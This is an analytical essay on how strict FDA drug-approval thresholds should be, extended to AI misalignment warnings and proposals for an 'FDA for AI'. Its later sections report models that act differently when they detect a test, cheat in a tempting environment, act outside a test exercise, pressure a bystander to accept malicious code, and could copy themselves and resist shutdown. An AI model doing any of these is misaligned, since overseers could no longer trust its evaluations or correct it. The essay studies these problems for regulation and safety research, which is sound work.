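The effect on vaccination is harder to measure. In a survey that April by KFF, a health research organisation, about one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about getting a COVID-19 vaccine, though some had only ruled out Johnson & Johnson's. Vaccinations nationally peaked at over three million doses a day in the week the pause began and then fell. The most eager adults had already had their doses by then, so the pace would have slowed anyway, but demand for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine never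 recovered.

Officials paused the vaccine over six cases that doctors could trace, while COVID-19 was killing around 700 Americans a day. The decision appears to fit the critics' predictions, but two other vaccines were plentiful by then and supplied more than nine in ten doses, so most people who wanted protection could still get it. A pause in December 2020, with no substitute, would have been much harder to justify on the same six cases.

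The critics have a better example from November 2025, when Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told his staff in an email that COVID-19 vaccines had contributed to the deaths of at least ten children, and set out a stricter approach to approving vaccines. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly condemned the email as a threat to evidence-based policy. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do*, an essay on an online forum, objected that Prasad had counted only the deaths from vaccines, and argued that a regulator must compare these with the deaths of people who have to go without them. The principle is sound, but the thousands of lives that vaccines saved were mostly those of older adults. To determine whether healthy children should have been vaccinated, Prasad would have needed to compare the child deaths he attributed to the vaccines with the number of children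 they had saved.

### Faster reviews and public refusals since 2025

Makary became commissioner in 2025 and set out to speed up the agency. In June he announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which promised certain drugs a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as an unmet medical need, domestic manufacturing or a lower price. In February 2026 he and Prasad introduced the one-trial default for approval. The agency also issued guidance on Bayesian statistics, a way of combining a trial's results with earlier evidence.

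McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner. These include a pill for weight loss and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. It is too early to tell whether reviewers missed anything by moving quickly.

Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the programme's timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. Peter Lurie, another former FDA official, objected that political appointees had a hand in the reviews. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, said many of the drugs might have qualified for existing fast routes anyway. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) sets out their criticisms of the programme, including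 that it favoured companies that met President Trump's demands. These criticisms don't show that speed itself did harm, but they do show that when officials choose which patients wait less, companies have a reason to court them.

Makary left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says the pilot continues. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. Some of Makary's other changes are also in doubt. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the FDA's Kyle Diamantas has retreated from policies that Makary had announced in journals, which is also how Makary and Prasad had announced the one-trial default.

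Another change from this period bears more directly on whether delay is invisible. For decades the FDA kept its complete response letters confidential, so the public knew only what companies chose to disclose about a refusal. In 2025 it began publishing the letters, and later began publishing them soon after they were sent, despite the legal and practical hurdles that Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response* describes. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped, but within three weeks the FDA had posted two prominent refusals.

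One went to Summit Therapeutics on 13 November for ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, wrote that the FDA would not overlook the drug's initial failure to extend survival. Summit replied that no approved treatment for these patients had met that standard either (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*). The other went a week later to Capricor Therapeutics for its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease of childhood. The FDA had already refused the therapy once. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, said the company would pursue every available path. She also accused the agency of citing a letter that Capricor had never received (Corbit, 2026, *A Letter That Never Arrived*).

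Both refusals were public. Summit's shares fell immediately, and anyone could read the FDA's reasons beside the company's complaint. Publication does not always help the company. Hobbs advises firms to assume, when they write their press releases, that investors will soon see the actual letter. But people who read both the FDA's reasons and the company's complaint still cannot tell whether the refusal was a wrongful delay, because that depends on whether the drug works.

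Delays are now visible for drugs that have a name, a completed trial and a company with shareholders. If a company abandoned a treatment years earlier because the trials would have cost too much, there is no letter to publish. The patients who would have taken it are as hard to identify as they were when Peltzman tried to count the missing drugs.

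## How strict an approval threshold should be

To show that the FDA was too slow, its critics need to know how much evidence the agency should demand, not only that it was once slower than other regulators. Decision theory offers a way to calculate this from the harm each kind of error does. The same calculation shows how far the threshold moves when officials give extra weight to visible harms.

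### When a risk is high enough to act on

Suppose someone must decide whether to hold back a product that is dangerous with probability p. Holding back a safe product does harm C_F, releasing a dangerous one does harm C_M, and correct decisions do no harm.

Holding the product back is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_F. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected harm is p × C_M. Holding it back is therefore better when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

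p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the decision-maker should hold the product back when it is more likely dangerous than safe. If releasing a dangerous product is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, a 10 percent chance of danger is enough to justify holding the product back. This threshold depends only on the loss ratio, the harm from one error divided by the harm from the other. The same formula applies equally to misalignment warnings.

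For a drug, C_F is the harm of a wrongful delay and C_M is the harm of a wrongful approval. Patients lose little if the FDA refuses a good hay fever drug, so a modest chance that the drug is harmful justifies a refusal. They lose far more if it refuses a good drug for a fatal disease, so for fatal diseases the FDA should refuse a drug only when it is very unlikely to work.

### A different threshold for each disease

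In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated these harms for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the harm to patients from each possible outcome by its probability and then picks the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

In their model, n patients take the drug in a trial and another n take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, or is useless and has side effects. N people have the disease. Each patient who takes a useless drug suffers harm c1, and each patient who goes without an effective one suffers harm c2.

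| | Harm if the FDA refuses it | Harm if the FDA approves it | Harm during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useless drug** | None | N × c1 | n × c1 |
| **Effective drug** | N × c2 | None | n × γ × N × c2 |

The last column shows why the best trial size in the model is not enormous. A larger trial harms more participants if the drug is useless, and makes everyone with the disease wait longer if it works. For each patient added to each group, the model sets the harm of the extra wait at a small fraction, γ = 0.00004, of the harm of refusing a drug that works. With 1,027 patients in each group, the wait does about 4 percent as much harm as a refusal (1,027 × 0.00004 = 0.041).

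Montazerhodjat and Lo took c2 from a national study of the burden of disease in 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The study weights each year of illness between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. The resulting severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better. The same calculation for Americans harmed by medical treatment gave c1 = 0.07, which the model uses for every disease.

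They assumed before each trial that the drug had a 50 percent chance of working. They then used the model to choose the trial's size and its false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug passes. The usual rate is 2.5 percent.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
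| **Lung cancer** | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| **HIV/AIDS** | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| **Diabetes** | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The customary rate is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which include breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, with 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

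Critics of the FDA welcomed the first version. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cited it under a heading that called the agency "far too conservative". The model supports that criticism for most of the diseases on the list, but the list consists of leading causes of death. For a mild disease with a severity of 0.01, the best false-positive rate is 0.4 percent, so the customary rule is too lax, allowing about six times that rate. Montazerhodjat and Lo wrote that it is "uninformed and vacuous" to call regulators too conservative or too aggressive without saying how bad the disease is.

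### Working out the threshold for pancreatic cancer

The model reduces a trial to one number, Z, which measures how much better the patients on the drug did than the others. Z varies by chance from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for a useless drug and d for an effective one. The average d increases with the drug's effect and the size of the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that an effective drug improves the outcome by one eighth of its standard deviation across patients, so d = √(n/2) / 8 for a trial with n patients per group. With 1,027 patients per group, d is 2.83.

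The FDA approves the drug if Z is above some critical value. To find the best one, start with how strongly a result points to an effective drug. A result of z is e^(dz − d²/2) times as likely if the drug works as if it is useless. Since the model starts from even odds, this number is also the odds, after the trial, that the drug works. Approval is the better choice when those odds multiplied by c2 exceed c1. Taking logarithms gives:

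critical value = d/2 + ln(c1/c2)/d

If both errors did equal harm, the second term would be zero and the critical value would lie halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, going without an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, so the critical value falls to 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. A useless drug exceeds that by chance 27.5 percent of the time, and an effective drug falls short 1.3 percent of the time. The paper reports a critical value of 0.587, which useless drugs exceed 27.9 percent of the time. The small difference probably comes from rounding in the published harm values.

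The general rule gives the same answer in another form. C_F / (C_F + C_M) is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07) = 0.91, so the FDA should refuse a pancreatic cancer drug only if it is more than 91 percent likely to be useless. This is less reckless than it may sound, because only about 1 percent of patients with the most advanced stage survive five years.

### Adding a visibility weight

Suppose that officials know all this but also expect more blame for a wrongful approval than for a wrongful delay. A visibility weight, v, can represent this effect. It is the factor by which a decision-maker over- or undercounts a harm because of how visible it is. If officials multiply c1, the harm of a useless drug, by v, the critical value rises by ln(v)/d.

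| Visibility weight | Critical value | Refuse if the chance that the drug is useless exceeds | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.35 | 95% | 36% | 0.7% |
| **1 (no distortion)** | 0.60 | 91% | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| **10** | 1.41 | 50% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| **47** | 1.96 | 18% | 2.5% | 19% |

If officials multiply the harm of approving a useless drug by 10, they treat it as 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 for going without an effective one. They therefore put the critical value near the midpoint and make the two errors about equally often. Measured by the unweighted harms, which are what patients actually suffer, a weight of 10 roughly doubles the expected harm from the FDA's decisions, and a weight of 47 multiplies it nearly fivefold. A weight of 2 adds only about 8 percent because, near the best threshold, the harm avoided through fewer wrongful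 approvals almost makes up for the harm from extra wrongful delays.

The weight could also be less than 1. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) argued that regulators may lean towards approval, because people see at once how many drugs an agency approves, while side effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also usually press for approval. Vioxx, whose harm was hard to trace, fits this account better than thalidomide does. The table's first row shows the result if officials count only half the harm of a useless drug.

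### Does the 2.5 percent rule reveal a bias?

For a trial of the size in the table's last row, the customary 2.5 percent rule would be best only if officials set c1, the harm of a useless drug, about 47 times higher. That would raise it from 0.07 to 3.3, on a scale where death counts as 1. Officials who accepted the model and still insisted on 2.5 percent would be treating a useless drug as more than three times as bad for a patient as dying.

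This is weaker evidence that officials overcount visible harm than it looks, because nobody at the FDA arrived at 2.5 percent by weighing the harms of pancreatic cancer. The figure is a convention, which according to Montazerhodjat and Lo came from industries such as manufacturing, where inspectors test the quality of products. The same calculation for prostate cancer, using the model's trial of 2,414 patients per group, gives an implied weight of about 0.28, which would mean that officials undercount the harm of a useless drug. It is hard to see why side effects would be so visible in one cancer and so easy to overlook in the other. A single convention applied to very different diseases explains both weights better.

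The implied weight also depends on the size of the trial. With 1,345 patients per group, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, the weight falls from 47 to about 30 for pancreatic cancer and rises from 0.28 to about 2 for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo had the same problem when they calculated what severity would justify the 2.5 percent rule. Their answer varied between 0.01 and 0.04 with the size of the trial, although the severity of a disease does not depend on how many patients are enrolled.

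The FDA does not hold every drug to this rule either. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the agency accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients with few options left. It approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial succeeded and another did not. But its traditional default of two trials was stricter than the single trial in the model.

### What the model leaves out

Assuming even odds probably overstates the chance that a drug entering a large trial works, given how few drugs pass Phase 3. To correct for this, the formula needs another term, the logarithm of the odds against the drug, divided by d. If 30 percent of candidates work, the critical value for pancreatic cancer rises to 0.90 and the best false-positive rate falls to 18 percent, which is still seven times the customary 2.5 percent. The customary rate would be best only if about one candidate in 48 were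 effective.

Montazerhodjat and Lo discuss an error in the other direction. They calculate that if a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60 percent chance of working, the best false-positive rate would jump to 51.2 percent. Much of the jump occurs because the best trial size in their model is also smaller. With the trial held at 1,027 patients per group, the rate would rise only to about 32 percent. They suggest that the FDA could estimate a drug's chance of working better than anyone else because it sees confidential data from many companies.

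The model also simplifies by using the same c1 for every disease. A cancer drug that damages the heart or bone marrow could do much more harm than the average medical treatment, and evidence from its early trials would be a better guide to that harm. But the model can also overstate a drug's harm, since it assumes that every useless drug has side effects.

The value of c2 is a more serious problem, because it equates the harm of refusing an effective drug with the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would remove all of it. Few drugs for advanced cancer come close to that, and the trial in the model is designed to detect an improvement of only one eighth of a standard deviation. If an effective drug relieved a tenth of the burden, c2 would fall from 0.71 to 0.071, the critical value would rise to 1.41, and the best false-positive rate would drop to 7.9 percent.

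A visibility weight of 10 has exactly this effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the harms and the odds. The implied weight of 47 could therefore reflect several factors at once. If effective drugs relieve a tenth of the burden and only one candidate in four works, they account for a factor of 30 (10 for the burden times 3 for the 3-to-1 odds against a candidate working), leaving a visibility weight of only 1.6 to explain the rest. The model estimates how overcounting visible harm would affect patients, but it isn't evidence that FDA officials do this.

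### Companies respond to the threshold

The model also assumes that companies submit the same drugs to the FDA whatever standard it sets. Carpenter and Ting (2007) dropped that assumption in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator. The company can run an experiment, apply for approval or give up, and each experiment and application costs money. The regulator sees the results and approves or refuses.

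A company with a poor product may give up if it expects a refusal, so the regulator's standard affects which products it has to judge. Carpenter and Ting found that a regulator can deter the worst products this way but not those just below its standard. Raising the standard still reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful refusals, as in the simpler model, but the errors also depend on companies' research costs. Wrongful approvals are more likely for companies with low costs, usually the large ones, when research is brief, and for companies with high costs when it is long.

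*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple example to show how a loose threshold can attract useless drugs. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones, and each company knows which kind it has. If approval is worth $100 million, a company testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average (0.05 × 100 − 10), so companies with useless drugs stay away and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing a useless drug earns $40 million on average, so they all apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be useless. A stricter threshold that passed only 0.5 percent of useless drugs would make testing them unprofitable again.

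They then applied this reasoning to the FDA, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. Under the traditional two-trial rule, a drug that does nothing has a 0.0625 percent chance of approval, so testing one pays only if approval would bring in more than $80 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.000625). If the FDA accepts one trial with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the required revenue falls to $10 billion. At the 27.9 percent rate that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for pancreatic cancer, it is about $180 million, and many drugs would earn more than that. Bates and colleagues criticized that proposal for not considering how companies would respond to looser thresholds.

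They acknowledge that their argument has limits. Companies seldom know that a drug is useless. One that knowingly tested a useless drug would risk lawsuits and its reputation, and insurers might refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence. The $50 million is also a deliberately low estimate, because a bluffing company would prefer a cheap trial. Bates and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who found that false-positive rates of up to 15 percent would still deter bluffing companies for an average drug. But companies have many abandoned drug candidates, and a looser threshold would make more of them worth testing.

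The best threshold is stricter when more of the candidate drugs are ineffective, because each drug is less likely to work. If ten useless pancreatic cancer drugs reached the FDA for every effective one, the critical value would rise by ln(10)/d, to 1.41. A visibility weight of 10 causes the same increase, but the stricter threshold protects patients when the cause is ineffective drugs. Someone who saw only the threshold could not tell whether officials were responding to blame or to a high share of ineffective drugs.

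A threshold can also be so strict that companies don't submit good drugs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) counted these drugs as errors, along with effective drugs the regulator refuses. In their model, as in that of Bates and colleagues, an easier test attracts weaker products, and a company with an inferior product runs the smallest trial allowed. A harder test discourages companies with good drugs that would earn little, such as those for rare diseases. Using data on three categories of drugs, Hossain and colleagues found that a threshold of 5 percent fitted the median revenues well. This gives some support to a conventional figure, on economic grounds unrelated to how severe a disease is.

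Bates and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a licence that limits how much a company may earn from a drug. The limit would be the cost of the trial multiplied by an "e-value", a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when a drug is useless. A company that knowingly tested a useless drug could then expect to earn no more than it spent on the trial. Strong evidence makes an e-value very large, so a company with an effective drug could still make a large profit. They prove that such licences give the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know how many applicants have useless drugs. The FDA does not limit profits, so adopting the scheme would require much more than a new statistical threshold.

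### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) is a step towards this way of thinking. A Bayesian analysis starts with a "prior", a statement of how likely different effects seemed before the trial, and updates it with the new data. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, the agency had promised the industry such a document in 2022, as part of the user-fee law's renewal.

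The guidance leaves the threshold for conventional trials where it was, with a false-positive rate of no more than 2.5 percent in almost every case. For Bayesian trials it describes three ways to decide what counts as success:

- A company can set its criteria so that the false-positive rate is still typically 2.5 percent.
- It can require a high enough probability, after the trial, that the drug works.
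- It can choose the criteria that minimise expected loss, taking into account the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of not approving an effective one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo used the last of these approaches. The guidance mentions the seriousness of the disease and whether other treatments exist. But it is non-binding, offers no values for the losses, and lets a company set aside the usual false-positive rate only if the FDA agrees. Witold, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, welcomed the option but pointed out that it takes up a single paragraph, and found it hard to imagine anyone designing a trial on that basis.

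Requiring a high probability that the drug works also implies a loss ratio. The guidance illustrates the method with a drug that has a 98 percent probability of being effective. If the FDA made 98 percent the minimum, it would be treating a wrongful approval as 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (0.98 ÷ 0.02). For pancreatic cancer, the harms in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model would justify a minimum of only 9 percent.

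The guidance also lets companies and reviewers replace the assumption of even odds. If several similar drugs have failed, for example, they can use a "skeptical prior" that gives a large benefit a low probability from the start, though the FDA says this has not been standard practice. But companies might choose priors that favour their own drugs. Sander Greenland, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Undark that he had seen studies in which a prior labelled "weakly informative" pushed the results strongly towards one conclusion. The FDA replied that its own review is the main safeguard.

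Someone would still have to put numbers on the losses. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed giving this job to an advisory board of patients, possibly joined by doctors, carers, companies and regulators, and leaving the final decision on each drug to the FDA. The board could still give too much weight to harms its members had seen. But if it published its estimates, anyone could calculate the threshold they implied, and officials who wanted a stricter one would have to give a reason other than fear of blame.

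## How far a misalignment warning resembles a drug application

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks against benefits when companies release systems widely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, quote his testimony and cite similar proposals from companies, researchers and campaigners. More recently Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the Trump administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter *Out of Control*, attacked the idea, using beta-blockers as its first example.

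Both sides assume that decisions about AI resemble decisions about drugs closely enough for the FDA's record to be a guide. The table matches the parts of a drug application with those of a misalignment warning.

| | Drug application | Misalignment warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | A molecule for a stated use | An AI model, its safeguards and the software around it |
| **Evidence** | Trials that the company runs to win approval | Bad behaviour in tests or in use |
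| **Decision** | The FDA approves, refuses or asks for more evidence | The developer, or sometimes a government, holds the system back, restricts it or carries on |
| **If nobody acts** | The drug stays off the market | The system usually stays in development or use |
| **Letting a dangerous product through** | Wrongful approval | Miss |
| **Who bears that error** | Patients who take the drug | Users, and possibly anyone else |
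| **Stopping a safe product** | Wrongful delay | False alarm |
| **Who bears that error** | Patients who go without, and the company | People who would have benefited, and the developer |

The match is poorest in the fourth row. A drug company has to make a case for a drug before selling it, whereas a misalignment warning is evidence against a system that its developer may never have had to justify. Such a warning is more like a report of side effects from a drug already on sale, such as the heart attacks on Vioxx or the six blood clots in April 2021. If governments required approval for AI, the developer would have to file an application, and any warnings would be one part of it.

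### The conditions that make drug approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator can then use the results to veto its release. They ask what conditions make this possible for drugs and whether frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, meets them. They take no position on whether approval regulation has been good for patients.

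A regulator needs a fixed product. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because the molecule in the pharmacy is the one from the trial. But people keep changing AI models after their initial training, for example by training them further or connecting them to software that lets them act on their own. In 2024 there was no clear rule for when a changed model counted as a new one. Frontier models are still not fixed products. When Anthropic's Claude Fable returned in 2026 after weeks offline, it had new guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute. The July test of Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results describe a different configuration from the one most customers use.

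The regulator must also know what kinds of harm to look for. Researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, and they know how often such damage leads to a transplant or death. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could list the possible harms of frontier AI. They compared tests of AI with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators now know some of what to look for in frontier AI. According to Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers names self-replication, self-improvement and deception. But these are behaviours rather than harms, and nobody can yet estimate how often deception in a test leads to harm outside the test.

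Of the conditions, AI has made the most progress on observable tests. The FDA sees drug trial results at roughly the same time as the company, while in 2024 AI developers disclosed what they chose to. Since then AISI has tested frontier models before release and published findings, and the EU code requires evaluations of high scientific quality. The process is harder to follow in the United States. The Cato Institute complains that the government justified its action against Fable with verbal evidence and no expert report. Drug regulators don't see everything either. Five years after the FDA approved its 2008 group of new drugs, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

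The last condition is that someone can estimate the probability of harm. A drug trial with thousands of patients records enough side effects to make an estimate, but nobody can yet estimate the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI, along with enforcement. A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, but a developer might train a model in secret or abroad, although the computing power required could reveal it. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, so a regulator that waits for the release date may act too late.

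Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for AI approval may not exist yet but could develop. The drug laws took most of a century to develop, starting in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as requiring developers to report incidents. However, American drug law advanced largely in response to disasters, in 1938 and 1962. They acknowledge that learning from disasters is poorly suited to the worst AI risks, because a society might not recover from the first disaster.

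### Whether anyone can undo the mistake

Withdrawing Vioxx could not help the patients who had already had heart attacks, but it kept the number of victims from growing. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it even faster, as the case of Fable shows. Withdrawal no longer works once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or a thief has copied them. It would also fail if a system had copied itself elsewhere and was resisting shutdown.

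The harm from a miss depends on how long it goes on, so the threshold depends on whether people can switch the system off. Suppose that when they can, a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. By the rule for drugs, they should hold the system back if it is more than 9 percent likely to be dangerous (1 ÷ 11). If nobody can switch it off, and a miss therefore does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 percent (1 ÷ 101).

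A false alarm is easier to correct, since a developer that has held back a safe model can release it later. But the later release can't help anyone who died in the meantime for lack of something the model would have made possible, just as with a delayed drug. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a temporary ban could become permanent, or push the work into secret programmes and less careful countries. These risks are serious for a worldwide moratorium but slight for a two-month hold on a single model.

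### Who gets hurt

In an interview in *Regulating AI*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell observed that the people a new medicine might harm are fairly obviously those who take it. Thalidomide, which harmed unborn children, was a terrible exception. With AI, harm to people other than the users could be the norm. In the July test, Mythos 5 pressured a person who had nothing to do with the experiment to accept malicious code, whereas participants in a drug trial have agreed to take part.

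AIDS patients could argue that the risk of an untested drug was theirs to take, but a company that wants to keep using a suspect AI system can't accept the risk on behalf of strangers. Gieringer's proposal to replace compulsory drug approval with warning labels has the same weakness when applied to AI, because a label informs the user but does not protect anyone else.

The benefits of AI also reach people who never use it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, since it could slow progress across the economy. These wider effects increase the harm from both wrongful approvals and wrongful delays, so the loss ratio could rise or fall.

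The FDA can accept weaker evidence for a pancreatic cancer drug than for a hay fever drug because different patients take them. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have reason to want very advanced AI sooner than young and healthy people do, since they have less time to wait and less to lose. But if such a system could kill everyone, launching it for those who accept the risk would also endanger those who don't.

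### Models that notice a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a molecule has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to patients acting differently when they know they are in a trial. Drug researchers deal with this in patients by giving some a placebo and not telling anyone who received which, so that any effect of being in a trial is the same in both groups. This doesn't work for AI, because the thing being tested is also what may detect the test.

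Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The AISI study, published on 2 December, warned that several of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

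A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

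In a small experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, so the exact figures mean little. But the fall for Fable 5.2 is hard to put down to chance, and it is what one would expect if the newer model behaves better when it believes someone is checking.

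Evaluators have already discounted a good result for this reason. Early in 2026 Apollo Research examined preliminary versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no severe misalignment. But Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test, according to a company document quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, another independent evaluator, named the same problem as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment of that model.

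A model that recognises a test can also cause a false alarm, if it misbehaves only because it believes its victims are simulated. But the follow-up experiments on Mythos 5 gave evidence against that explanation, so evaluators should be more reluctant to discount bad behaviour in a test than good behaviour.

### Nobody knows the error rates

Before a drug trial begins, the company and the FDA can set the chance that a useless drug will pass, usually 2.5 percent, and calculate the chance that an effective one will fail. The equivalent figures for a misalignment test would be the share of safe models that fail it and the share of dangerous models that pass. To measure these, evaluators would need many models they already knew to be safe or dangerous, and they don't have them.

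Evaluators can measure error rates for narrower questions. AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations and checked it against cases that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, the institute treats its counts as minimum figures. The check gives an error rate for detecting cheating, but not for judging whether a model that cheats is dangerous.

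More runs of the same test don't solve the problem. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, and allowing only for chance, the true rate under those conditions would plausibly lie between about 11 and 35 percent. Unlike a drug trial with 43 patients, which samples 43 people, the 43 runs all sampled one model. The rate for ordinary office work with the safeguards on can't be calculated from these results.

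To see why this matters for a decision, suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that 5 percent of safe models fail the test.

| Dangerous models that fail the test | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 64% | 2.3% |
| **50%** | 53% | 5.5% |
| **20%** | 31% | 8.6% |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5 percent. A developer whose model passed should then release it if the first row is correct, but hold it back if either of the other rows is correct. Since nobody knows which row is correct, a pass isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. A fail justifies holding the model back in all three rows.

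According to Apollo Research, the EU code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the tests. This is sensible, but without the error rates, the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

### Counting the people who die while AI waits

Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He argues that the decision to build it should be compared to a patient's decision whether to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette.

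His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. Usually there is a third option, to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's next model, a share m₀ of people die each year before the launch (2.5 percent) and a much smaller share m₁ afterwards (0.07 percent), while research reduces the risk at a rate r. He derives the best launch date, and rearranging his formula gives the risk at that date:

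risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 69% | None |
| **10%** | 19% | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

When research makes little progress, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer, so the best choice in the model is to launch at a risk that most people would find appalling. When progress is fast, it is better to wait until the risk is low.

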